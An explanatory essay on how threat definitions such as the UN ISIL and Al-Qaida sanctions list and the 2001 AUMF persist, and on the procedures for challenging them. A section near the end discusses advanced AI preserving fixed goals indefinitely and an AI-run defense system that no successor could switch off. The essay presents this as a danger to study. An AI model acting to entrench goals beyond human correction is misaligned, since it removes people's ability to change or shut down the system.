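# Keeping threat definitions open to challenge after they are adopted

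## What a threat definition is and how one gets adopted

A threat definition is the rule that determines what a defense system acts against, together with the list that officials draw up under that rule. Sanctions committees, drug regulators, border agencies and antivirus software makers all use threat definitions. People often write them quickly and with partial information, about a danger that may later change or pass. What happens to a definition after it is adopted depends on whether anyone can challenge it, before whom, and with what chance of changing it. Legislatures, courts and international bodies have created procedures for this, including petitions, rules about who must prove what, expiry dates, and reviewers required to disagree.

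### One list, three levels

The United Nations Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and organizations linked to Al-Qaida and to ISIL (also known as Islamic State or Da'esh). In December 2025 the list included 252 individuals and 89 entities. Every state must freeze the assets of everyone on the list, stop arms from reaching them, and bar the listed individuals from entering unless they are its own nationals. The rules behind the list are public and make it easy to distinguish the three levels of a threat definition: the criterion, the list entry and the flag.

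The criterion is the general rule for what makes someone a threat. Its current wording is in a draft resolution of June 2024, the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2024), which is named after the country that submitted it. Anyone "associated with" ISIL or Al-Qaida is eligible for listing. Association covers financing, planning or carrying out the groups' acts, supplying them with arms, recruiting for them, or "otherwise supporting" them or any of their cells, affiliates, splinter groups or derivatives. A further paragraph makes anyone who supports an associated person eligible too. The Council adopted the draft as resolution 2734 by fourteen votes to none, with Russia abstaining (UN Security Council meeting record, 2024).

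A list entry is a named person, group, substance or product that a designator has placed under the criterion. For the ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions list, the designator is a committee of all fifteen Security Council members. The committee added entry QDi.438 on 26 March 2026. *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (UN Security Council, 2026) gives the entry's reference number, a name in four parts and the name in its original script. The Council's other release that day covers QDi.437, and another release (UN Security Council, 2026) covers an addition on 30 March. The committee therefore added three entries within a week, after adding only one in all of 2025.

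The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set out how a name gets on the list. A member state submits the name on a standard form, with identifying details and a statement of case, which gives its reasons for thinking the person meets the criterion. The state need not have charged or convicted the person, because the sanctions are meant to prevent acts, not punish them. Committee members then have ten full working days to object. A single objection stops the listing at this stage, though the Chair can seek a compromise and the matter can go to the full Council. If nobody objects, the name goes on the list. A member who wants more time can place a hold, but unless a resolution sets another deadline, a proposal still pending after six months, or nine in extraordinary circumstances, counts as approved.

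Silence therefore counts as consent, both in the first ten days and at the end of a hold. The person concerned has no role in the process. The Committee normally meets in closed session, and the UN Secretariat writes to the states involved only after the listing. Those states must then try to inform the person.

A flag is one application of the definition to a case, by an official or a machine. The Council encourages states to pass the list to banks, airports, customs agents and charities, and to press company and property registries to screen their databases against it regularly. For example, when a bank's software matches a customer's name to an entry on the list, the match is a flag.

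How much a successful challenge can change depends on the level at which someone brings it. A man whose account is frozen because he shares a name with a listed person can write to an office in New York called the Focal Point. According to the UN Security Council's page on the office, it accepts communications from people who have suffered sanctions through mistaken identity. He sends photo identification, and the Committee is supposed to reply within 60 days. If he convinces it, his own trouble may end, but the entry that caused the match stays unchanged, and the next person with that name has to start again.

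A UN Security Council report on the Focal Point's work directs removal requests from people who are actually on the list to the Office of the Ombudsperson, which examines each request and reports to the Committee. One such request ended in a removal on 21 February 2025, which the Council announced in *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). The removal did not change the criterion for listing. A state that requests a removal should explain why the person no longer meets that criterion. The Office's *For Future Petitioners* gives similar advice to people who apply for themselves, and suggests steps that show "disassociation", such as following a disassociation programme. Petitioners can argue that they do not meet the criterion, but the procedure has no obvious place for arguing that the criterion is too broad.

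Only the Council itself can change the criterion, and in 2024 it broadened it. As the United Nations reported at the time, the Council recognized that rape, enslavement, abduction and trafficking may qualify a person for listing when ISIL, Al-Qaida or their associates use them as a tactic of terrorism. Changing the criterion does not remove outdated names from the list either, because a correction at one level reaches another only if a person or rule applies it there. In the preamble to the same resolution, the Council reminded its own Committee to remove, case by case, those who no longer meet the criteria.

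### How an issue becomes a threat

The Committee's guidelines cover the step from criterion to entry. The best-known account in political science of how a criterion comes to exist is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. The book describes a process called securitization, in which someone presents an issue as an existential threat so that others will accept extraordinary measures against it. This approach is known as the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where it took shape.

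A securitizing actor, usually a person or body with authority, declares that something is in mortal danger. This "referent object" may be a state, an economy, a nation or an ecosystem. If the audience, which can be the public or a narrower political or military elite, believes the declaration, the actor gains room for an "extraordinary measure", an action outside the ordinary rules of politics. Until the audience agrees, the declaration is only a "securitizing move", which can fail. Something can do great harm without being treated as a threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet societies accept them as a given and have treated terrorism as a supreme danger since 2001.

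E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, uses ISIL as an example. It begins with Prime Minister David Cameron, who asked the House of Commons on 2 December 2015 to back military action in Syria, citing "a fundamental threat to our security" and arguing against waiting any longer. President François Hollande had already declared France at war after the Paris attacks of 13 November. He announced border controls and a state of emergency, and France increased its strikes in Syria in the following months. E-IR counts the French case as a successful securitization. It does not deny that ISIL exists or that it organized attacks in Europe, but it argues that when leaders call the attacks an act of war, they help to bring a war about and rule out other ways of handling the problem.

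The UN criterion fits the scheme fairly well. The Council is the actor, international peace and security is the referent object, the other member states are the audience, and the extraordinary measure is a worldwide freeze on a person's assets without a conviction. List entries fit it much less well. By the time QDi.438 came before the Committee, nobody needed persuading that ISIL was an existential threat, and the entry could be approved if no member objected within ten working days. Any public argument is about the criterion, and the entries that follow are handled as office routine.

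Later scholars saw this weakness in the theory. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes research on security practices such as border fences, specialist agencies, and security databases that officials link with databases from other fields. These practices can turn migration, for instance, into a security threat without a dramatic speech. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reopen a definition, because there may have been no moment when an audience consented to it, and so no decision to revisit.

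The reverse process is desecuritization, by which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde meant the return of an issue from "emergency mode" to normal political bargaining. Wæver had already argued for it in a 1989 working paper, where he attacked the assumption that more security is always better. A government can desecuritize a group it still considers dangerous, for example by taking it off a sanctions list and leaving its members to the police and the criminal courts.

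Scholars disagree about whether desecuritization should always be the goal. Claudia Aradau thinks it should, because she sees the logic of security as inherently exclusionary and undemocratic. Ken Booth, who equates real security with people's freedom from fear and constraint, objects that a general preference for desecuritization plays down real insecurities such as human rights abuses. Some writers go further and want governments to securitize climate change in order to mobilize enough resources.

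Rita Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) offers a way to decide case by case whether securitization is justified, which she calls just securitization theory and models on just war theory. She argues that securitization would always be objectionable if no threats were real, but some are, so it can sometimes be the right choice. The analyst therefore has to separate objective existential threats from merely perceived ones. When the threat comes from another actor, Floyd examines that actor's intentions and capabilities and compares what it says with what it does. She also holds that a just securitization must stop once the threat that justified it is gone, and that an unjust one must stop at once.

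The test of intentions and capabilities has drawn the heaviest criticism. In a master's thesis at Central European University, *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) challenges it with the literature on the security dilemma, in which one state arms out of fear and its neighbours read this as aggression. Fear and aggression produce the same stockpile, so conduct is a poor guide to intention, and outsiders can seldom measure capabilities well either. Rataj concludes that the theory cannot support the use Floyd makes of it, and would judge the morality of securitization by its process, based on who gets to speak and which audience gets to refuse.

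This objection seems right about the difficulty, but it does not weaken the part of Floyd's theory about endings, and arguably makes it more important. If designators cannot be sure at the start that a threat is real, they need an occasion to reconsider when they know more. Floyd states a duty to stop, but somebody still has to be responsible for noticing when to stop. A definition can also outlast its threat simply because changing it has become too hard, which is known as lock-in.

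### Defenses that act by themselves

Mistakes in a threat definition matter more when no person reviews a match before the defense acts. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of molecular nanotechnology, proposed "active shields" against microscopic machines that copy themselves and spread. These automated defenses would be made of tiny devices that worked somewhat like white blood cells and attacked dangerous replicators of every sort. Because intelligent opponents would keep designing new threats, the shield would need a general criterion rather than a fixed list of known threats, and would have to apply it without human approval. In the UN system, a committee, a national authority and a bank employee all act before an account is frozen, and any of them may spot a mistake. An active shield would identify a threat and attack it in one step.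 A fault in its criterion would repeat wherever the shield operated, and nobody could restore a harmless thing it had destroyed the way a bank can unfreeze an account.

Later writers have tried to avoid handing such a system to a single authority. *Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller, looks for versions of active shields that many parties would run and watch together. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for speeding up defensive and decentralized technologies. He separates cyber defense, where reasonable people easily agree on who the attacker is, from the defense of public information, where they often do not. Many independent defenders can stop any one of them from abusing the system, but where people disagree about what counts as an attack, the defenders still need a common definition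 or a way to live with several. If they all copy the same definition, its errors are as widespread as they would be under a single authority.

Whether people or machines apply it, a definition can come open again at six points:

- Someone asks for a change, and the designator has a duty to answer.
- The designator has to justify the definition or an entry and fails to prove its case.
- The measure reaches an expiry date, and its supporters do not renew it.
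- A reviewer whose assigned duty is to argue against the definition raises an objection that the designator cannot dismiss.
- A person whom an official or a machine has flagged appeals, and the result reaches those who maintain the rule.
- The people who draft the definition change, and their successors do not share the assumptions of the first group.

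## Why the first definition adopted tends to stay

Openings like these can go unused for decades while a definition stays in force long after its threat has changed. Economists first studied this kind of persistence in markets, and political scientists then found it in laws and agencies. Its four main causes on a threat list are default retention, removal veto, sunk investment and missing evidence.

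### Lock-in in markets and in politics

Some things become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more useful to one railway if connecting lines use the same gauge. The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) analyzes how increasing returns affect competition and is the usual starting point for the theory of lock-in.

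A small version of his model, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Two new technologies, A and B, are on sale. Half of all buyers think A is worth six points more than B, and the other half think the reverse. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each purchase adds one point to that technology's value for all later buyers. At first people buy the one they prefer. But if enough buyers who prefer A happen to come early, A gets seven purchases ahead, and its lead then outweighs the six-point preference. From then on even buyers who prefer B choose A, so the lead keeps growing. Starting from a tie, one technology gets seven ahead after 49 purchases on average, and each is equally likely to do so. If A starts with a lead of four, its chance of winning rises to 11 in 14, or about 79%.

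Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology, that nobody can predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and that standard taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge it. In the example, once A is 30 purchases ahead, a buyer who prefers B gains 24 points more from buying A. A subsidy for B would therefore have to exceed 24 points and rise with every further sale of A. Arthur had already stressed in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that small events do not always average out.

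Threat definitions have increasing returns too. Two agencies that use the same list can exchange files without translating them, and a bank that screens against the list its partners use has fewer disputes with them. A later definition might be more accurate and still fail to replace the first, because the first already has users.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that these self-reinforcing dynamics should be common in politics, and probably stronger there than in markets. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists the four features of politics he relied on. Political goals need collective action, so a lone dissenter achieves little. Institutions are dense, so changing one disturbs others. Whoever holds authority can use it to gain more. Politics is complex and opaque, which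 makes it hard to tell which rule caused which result. Statutes also usually lack the kind of competition that can take customers away from a firm with a bad product.

### Four causes on a threat list

Under default retention, an entry stays on the list unless someone acts to remove it. The person may leave the group, or the group may dissolve, but nobody may notice that the entry is out of date unless someone has a duty to review it. Officials also have a reason to leave names on the list. An official who removes one may be blamed for whatever that person does next, while few people will ever ask who left a harmless name on it.

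People also favor the existing option when they do compare the alternatives. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave participants several hypothetical choices, including how to invest money inherited from a great-uncle. The options were a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some participants were told that they had inherited cash. Others were told that most of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing in taxes and commissions. An option attracted more people when it was already in place, although its merits were the same. Faculty members showed the same tendency in their real choices of health plans and retirement programs.

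The result has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes two pre-registered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants, that repeated four of the original scenarios and found strong support in three, including one about dividing a budget. An official reviewing a list entry faces a similar choice, with "keep" as the option already in place. But the participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, so the experiments cannot show how large the effect is among professionals reviewing real cases.

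A removal veto lets one or a few members block a removal. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He showed that policy tends to become more stable as veto players become more numerous and their preferences further apart. Suppose three committee members must all agree on how broad a definition should be, from 0 (very narrow) to 10 (very broad). Their ideals are 3, 5 and 8, and the definition stands at 5. The threat then shrinks, and each member's ideal falls by two points, to 1, 3 and 6. All three now want a narrower definition than before, but it stays at 5 because the member at 6 will reject any move below that.

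A rule that lets one objection stop a decision can protect a person from being listed, but once the person is listed, the same rule protects the entry from being removed.

Sunk investment makes an adopted definition hard to replace. An agency sets up a unit to apply it, suppliers build databases around its categories, and lawyers develop arguments that depend on its wording. The cost of rebuilding all this is a real reason to keep even a bad definition, though the money already spent is not. The people who know the definition best, and whom a minister is likely to ask, also depend on it for their work. Pierson took a related point from the economic historian Douglass North, who observed that where institutions reward piracy, people invest in becoming good pirates.

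Once the target is suppressed or the file is secret, little evidence can show that the definition was wrong. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the reasons for a listing. Suppression hides evidence too, because the better a defense works, the less its results show about whether it is still needed. Suppose an official thinks a listed group is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Under sanctions, a dangerous group has a 2% chance of attacking in any year, and a harmless one never attacks. After ten quiet years, the official should still think there is a 45% chance that the group is dangerous. Without sanctions, a dangerous group might have a 30% chance of attacking each year, and ten quiet years would lower the estimate to about 3%.

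### The arithmetic of persistence

The four causes all lower the chance that an entry comes off the list in a given year. If that chance is h and stays the same, the probability that the entry survives t years is (1 − h)^t. Setting this equal to one half gives the half-life, the time after which half of such entries would be gone:

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − h)

| Yearly chance of removal | Half-life | Share left after 25 years |
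|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 78% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 28% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 7% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.4% |

A definition is removed only if someone asks, the evidence supports removal, and no member blocks it, so the chances of these multiply. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1 in 5 chance that anyone asks for a removal, a 1 in 2 chance that the available evidence supports it, and a 1 in 10 chance that no member blocks it. The yearly chance of removal is then 1%, which gives an entry a half-life of 69 years. Requiring someone to raise the question every year would increase the chance to 5% and shorten the half-life to 13.5 years. Abolishing the veto alone would increase the chance to 10%, and doing both would increase it to 50%, with a half-life of one year. Fixing one cause can still leave an entry in place for a long time if the others remain.

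Real entries differ in how hard they are to remove, which can mislead anyone who judges a system by its removal rate. Suppose half the entries on a list have a 20% chance of removal each year and the other half have a 1% chance. Officials remove about 10% of the list in the first year but only about 3% of what remains in the eleventh, although no entry has become harder to remove. The rate falls because most of the entries with a 20% chance are gone, and nearly nine in ten of those left have a 1% chance.

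### The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, both houses of the US Congress passed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (AUMF, 2001). President George W. Bush signed it on 18 September. It lets the President use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those who did. The law names no group. Its criterion refers to one past event, which ought to keep the category small, and the President decides who meets it.

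The 2001 law also has no expiry date. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress permits otherwise. The 2001 law states that it counts as that permission, so it removed the one deadline that would have applied automatically.

The category grew through interpretation. In a March 2009 brief in litigation over detainees at Guantanamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba, the Justice Department claimed authority to detain members and substantial supporters of al-Qaida, the Taliban or "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the 2001 text. Federal courts accepted the government's authority over people in those groups, and Congress endorsed the wording for detention in a defense act for fiscal year 2012. According to the Crisis Group, an organization that studies armed conflict, the Obama administration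 then borrowed theories from the detention cases to justify lethal operations against al-Qaida in the Arabian Peninsula in Yemen and al-Shabaab in Somalia.

The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016) defined an associated force as an organized, armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaida or the Taliban and was fighting with them against the United States or its coalition partners. Sympathy or a shared ideology was not enough. The report named the groups the United States was directly attacking, including al-Shabaab, al-Qaida's Yemeni branch and ISIS. *ISIS, Shabaab, and al Qaeda in India*, from the advocacy organization Human Rights First, points out that al-Shabaab and al-Qaida's branches in Yemen, North Africa and Syria did not exist on the day of the September 11 attacks. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military interventions,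 makes the same point about ISIS and adds that fighting alongside another group has no formal definition in international law.

The *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework*, covering 2019, added al-Qaida's North African branch to the list but no longer named al-Qaida members in Libya as a separate category. The 2001 law's wider reach remained. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), covering 2025, records "No change" in the law's scope, the groups it covers and the criteria for targeting. It cites the law for strikes on two ISIS sites in Sokoto State, Nigeria, on 25 December 2025. The report's opening attributes the use of force in Nigeria to the President's constitutional powers, so the administration may think it could act without the law.

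The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force was still in effect in September 2026. In *Looking Back*, written for the National Constitution Center, Bomboy (2026) cites a 2021 Brown University study that found presidents had relied on the law in at least 22 countries. On 30 September 2026, Dixon argued in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations had stretched it beyond any reasonable interpretation. A repeal bill by Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie would end it 240 days after the bill's enactment. Legilist's *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025) lists the last action as a referral to committee on 16 December 2025.

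All four causes appear in this history. Default retention is the plainest, since Congress can keep the law by doing nothing. At a House committee hearing he chaired, Michael McCaul noted that 90% of current House members had not been there when Congress enacted the law. A 1957 resolution meant to counter Soviet influence in the Middle East is an even clearer case. *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mike Lee, announced a bill to repeal it in July 2026. No president had ever invoked the resolution, and it had outlived the Soviet Union by more than thirty years.

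The President can usually block the repeal of a power he holds, because repeal takes a new law, which needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The War Powers Resolution lets Congress act without his signature through a concurrent resolution, but only for hostilities that Congress has not authorized. Even then, this route is weak. In the dispute over the 2026 war with Iran, the House passed such a resolution by 215 votes to 208, according to *House votes to limit Trump's Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke* (DeChalus, Ferris and Kim, 2026). But administrations of both parties have called the route unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, and in November the Senate rejected another resolution by 51 votes to 48.

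A committee chair can also hold up repeal. The 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq had far fewer defenders, and the House voted to repeal them in 2021, as did the Senate in 2023 and 2025 (JURIST, *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations*, 2025). Responsible Statecraft reported that McCaul had said he would consider repealing the 2002 law only together with a replacement for the 2001 one. Congress could not agree on a replacement. It finally repealed the Iraq laws in December 2025 as part of a defense bill.

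The way governments talk about ending an authority reflects what they have already invested in it. Heritage Foundation's *Repeal the 1991 and 2002 Gulf and Iraq War Authorizations* supported ending the Iraq laws, but noted that every administration since Bush had relied on the 2001 authorization to target and detain people. That authorization is still the legal basis for detention at Guantanamo. Just Security's *After the AUMF* recalls that even with the Iraq law, the Obama administration resisted a 2011 attempt to set an end date because it wanted open-ended authority for "windup activities". It did not support repeal until two years after the President had declared the war over.

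Missing evidence made it hard to argue about which groups belonged on the list of associated forces. In 2013 the list was classified. The Pentagon explained that publishing it would boost the groups' credibility, according to congressional researchers quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. By 2016 the White House had named groups, but it called much of the underlying intelligence "necessarily sensitive". McCaul said that counterterrorism operations had saved the country from many attacks. He may well have been right, but the absence of attacks also fits a much smaller threat.

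Some people caught by the definition won their cases. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a US citizen detained as an enemy combatant must be able to contest the basis of his detention before a neutral decision-maker. The government later released Yaser Hamdi. The ruling changed how officials could apply the law to a citizen but did not change the law's criterion.

In this case, the text has also stayed the same for twenty-five years while its reach has changed, a difference the word "lock-in" can obscure. Officials could widen the category by their own determination, but an outsider who wanted to narrow it needed an act of Congress or a court ruling. The first definition stayed in the sense that it was hard for anyone to withdraw.

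### Whether advanced AI could make a definition permanent

Definitions have so far reliably lost their hold over time, as officials retire, agencies merge and governments fall. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work humans do, could remove much of this turnover. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed statement of goals exactly. AI systems that understood the goals could apply them to new situations, and an institution could compare its AI systems with stored copies and replace any that had drifted. If the institution also had no serious military or economic rival, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In the formula, a yearly removal chance of one in a million gives a half-life of about 693,000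 years.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while human institutions keep deliberating at their usual pace. Societies would then make some lasting choices in a hurry. They could not leave all of these choices to wiser AI advisers, because some would have to be made before such advisers existed. The 2001 law, which Congress passed in three days, is a modest precedent for this worry.

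One reply is that Finnveden and his co-authors describe what would be feasible under demanding conditions. Someone would have to build AI that reliably keeps to its given goals, and then gain enough power that no rival could overturn the arrangement. If several powers remain, competition can still force changes. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), also doubts the rapid growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, partly because good ideas get harder to find. If he is right, institutions would have more time, though the finished systems would be no less durable.

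The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that large software systems become harder to adapt as people modify them, until somebody replaces them. Storing copies partly solves this, because an institution can go back to an unmodified version, but that version then has to work in a world it was not built for. Fixed goals may have a similar problem. A sentence in the 2001 law came to cover groups that nobody had in mind when Congress wrote it, even though its wording never changed. Finnveden and his co-authors propose preserving minds that understand the intention behind the words as well as the words themselves. This might work, but it depends on those minds giving the same answer after centuries of new cases, which nobody has tested.

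AI could also make definitions easier to change. If nobody reviews old entries because reviewing takes too many hours, faster analysis with AI could weaken default retention considerably. It would do little about a removal veto, since a member who wants to keep an entry can ignore even a good report.

The argument seems strongest where it concerns power. Institutions already keep definitions for decades without AI, and a new government or a rival with different ideas often ends them. An AI-run defense system that no successor could switch off would remove that safeguard, even if it didn't last a million years.

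### The case for stability

Some persistence is useful. Samuelson and Zeckhauser accepted that keeping the status quo can be rational when change is costly or its results are uncertain. A bank needs to know in advance which customers it must refuse, and people can avoid forbidden conduct only if the rule stays the same long enough for them to learn it. A shared list is hard to replace, but being shared also makes it useful.

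Another reason is deterrence, because an adversary who expects the other side to lose interest has little cause to change its behavior. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a version of this argument in June 2026, when he told CNN that limiting the President's powers over Iran would weaken American leverage in the peace negotiations. McCaul argued for keeping a broad counterterrorism law because the danger would last a long time, citing the 9/11 Commission's view that the struggle would take decades.

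The hardest objection to reviewing a threat list is that dangerous groups can talk their way off it by changing their names, renouncing violence in public and waiting. Suppose a list has 100 entries, of which 20 no longer belong there. A reviewer correctly removes 16 of them and wrongly removes 8 of the other 80, so a third of all removals are mistakes. Now suppose the listed groups learn what convinces the reviewer, and wrongful removals rise to 24. The review then does more good than harm only if a wrongful removal does less than two thirds as much harm as a wrongful retention. Wrongly removing a group that is planning mass murder plainly does more harm than that.

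How much this matters depends on whether the designator can reverse a mistaken removal. The UN committee can list someone again after ten working days if no member objects, but money can move much faster than that. Deterrence can also be a reason to allow removals. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must come with an assurance. If the target expects punishment whatever it does, it has no reason to comply, so a group that knows it can never leave the list gains nothing by disarming.

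The risk of deception is therefore a good reason to demand strong proof before removing an entry, especially one that concerns violence. It is a much weaker reason to refuse to hear a request for removal, because a designator that never examines the evidence cannot tell a group that has disarmed from one that is pretending to have done so.

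## Who may ask for a change

A petition is a request to change a threat definition that the designator has a duty to consider. Anyone can write to a minister, but the minister is free to ignore the letter. How much the duty is worth depends on six details:

- who has standing to file: the listed person, anyone affected, or any member of the public
- whether a petition can reach a flag, a list entry or the criterion
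- how often a person can try again after a refusal
- when an answer is due
- whether the designator must give reasons
- whether the measure stays in force in the meantime

A procedure for requesting changes can be strong on one point and weak on another. US drug law lets any interested party ask the government to reclassify a substance, but it sets no deadline for an answer, and the first marijuana petition was rejected only after twenty-two years. The most careful procedure at the United Nations has a timetable of months, but only people and organizations on the list can use it, and few of them do.

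### Two channels at the United Nations

The Security Council first sanctioned a named individual in April 2000, when it listed Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. It then had no procedure for hearing a listed person who wanted to be removed. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) traces how one developed and quotes a senior UN official who recalled that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". From 2002 a listed person could ask his own government to take up his case with the state that had proposed him, but this did not help if his own government wanted him listed.

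In 2006 the Council set up the Focal Point, the New York office that also handles complaints of mistaken identity, so that listed people could submit requests directly. It passed requests to the right sanctions committee without assessing them, except to decide whether a repeat request contained anything new. Meanwhile, European courts were objecting to sanctions that nobody could properly challenge, most famously in the case of the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi. In 2009 the Council responded by creating the Office of the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer for the Al-Qaida list only (now the ISIL and Al-Qaida list).

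Lionel Dumont's petition to have his name removed is a good example of how the Ombudsperson works. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), the Office sent the petition to the Committee on 28 December 2023, and six months of information-gathering followed. In this phase the Ombudsperson asks Committee members, the state that proposed the listing and the petitioner's home state for substantive information, with documents where possible. Next came a dialogue phase, which lasted four months in Dumont's case. The Ombudsperson normally uses this phase to interview the petitioner in person, which he considers essential for judging someone's credibility and state of mind. He submitted his report on Dumont on 28 October 2024 and presented it on 23 December, and the Committee removed Dumont's name on 21 February 2025.

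The report ends with a recommendation. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless all fifteen members agree to reject it, a rule called reverse consensus. Biersteker and van den Herik note that the members have never rejected one.

The Committee decided five of these cases between July 2024 and March 2025, and each took between twelve and a half and fourteen months. It refused three of the petitions on the day the Ombudsperson presented his report. The two successful petitioners waited about two months after the presentation for a decision. Sanctions stay in force throughout, so these two remained under sanctions during that wait even though the Ombudsperson thought they should come off the list.

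A petition can challenge only the entry, and only as it stands today. In the UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, explained that he looks at the information available now and makes no assumptions about what the Committee had before it when it listed the person. Even if he finds too little to show that the petitioner ever had a link to Al-Qaida or ISIL, his report is not a review of the original decision.

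The rules on reasons and repeat requests have become somewhat clearer. Since 2024 every petitioner, successful or not, has received a redacted copy of the full report instead of a summary. The public receives neither. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports in cases that end in removal, but he worried that governments would then share less with him. A refused petitioner can apply again only with additional information. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the Office returned one repeat request that had none.

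The Office also depends on governments that may not answer. It has 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information. In the two cases it completed in the six months to September 2024, seven states did not reply.

The Focal Point's record is harder to interpret. As of 5 March 2024, according to United Nations figures, it had received 124 requests and processed 116, and 58 people remained on their lists. Some requests were second or third attempts by the same person, so these totals don't give a success rate. Results also varied between committees. On the Liberia list, 11 people came off and 7 stayed, while on the list for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one came off and 8 stayed.

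In July 2024 the Council gave the Focal Point more to do, and the new design borrows heavily from the Ombudsperson's procedure:

| | Ombudsperson | Focal Point under the 2024 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Lists covered | ISIL and Al-Qaida | The other fourteen UN sanctions regimes |
| Who may file | Listed people and entities | Listed people and entities |
| Time allowed | Four months to gather information and two for dialogue, both extendable | Up to four months to gather information, then two for dialogue |
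| Product | Report with a recommendation | Report without a recommendation |
| Committee's part | Removal takes effect unless all fifteen members reject it | Committee makes its own decision |
| Sanctions meanwhile | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The missing recommendation matters most, because reverse consensus has nothing to apply to without one. Biersteker and van den Herik count 879 UN listings in 2025, of which 536, or 61%, fall under the Focal Point, so most people under UN sanctions have the weaker channel. They want the Focal Point's reports to let readers see what the recommendation would have been, and they want committees to decide every petition as a matter of course. They also worry that the weaker channel may come to seem normal, since it covers fourteen regimes and the Ombudsperson covers one. If the Council ever ended the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions, the stronger model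 would disappear with them.

Scholars have asked whether an official without a judge's powers can adequately replace a court. In a 2023 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, Andrej Lang studied the Ombudsperson as an alternative to adjudication and took a largely favorable view of what such an office can achieve. Biersteker and van den Herik are more reserved. They think the Ombudsperson gives petitioners an effective remedy in practice but not in law, because the body that made the listing still makes the final decision.

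Their evidence comes partly from litigation. Courts around the world concluded 50 challenges to UN listings between 2000 and 2023. Of the nineteen that ended before the Ombudsperson started work in 2010, all but one concerned the counter-terrorism list. Since 2017, all thirteen concluded cases have come from people on other lists, who cannot go to the Ombudsperson. They take this as a sign that the Office works and that courts accept it, and some courts have indeed declined to hear a case until the person has been through the Ombudsperson's process.

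That reading is plausible, but the numbers alone are not enough to establish it. Most of the early litigation followed a burst of listings between 2001 and 2003, and lawsuits would probably have dwindled anyway as those cases were settled. The Swiss foreign ministry paid for the research, and Switzerland belongs to a group of thirteen states that has campaigned for these reforms. The article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Swiss government's position.

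After a person is removed from a UN sanctions list, banks and other private bodies that carry out the sanctions may keep flagging them as a risk because they were once listed, so they still have trouble opening an account.

### Reading the success rate

By September 2024 the Ombudsperson process had produced 102 decisions, granting 71 petitions and denying 31. By late March 2025 it had produced 105, granting 72 and denying 33. Petitioners select themselves, so the 69% success rate does not mean that more than two-thirds of the list is wrong. People with a good case have more reason to apply than people still working for Al-Qaida, who have little reason to want an interview with an investigator.

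The success rate of applications can be far from the share of entries that are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 100 entries on a list are wrong and the reviewer never makes a mistake. If 10 of the wrongly listed people and 5 of the others apply, 67% of applications succeed. If everyone on the list applies, 20% succeed.

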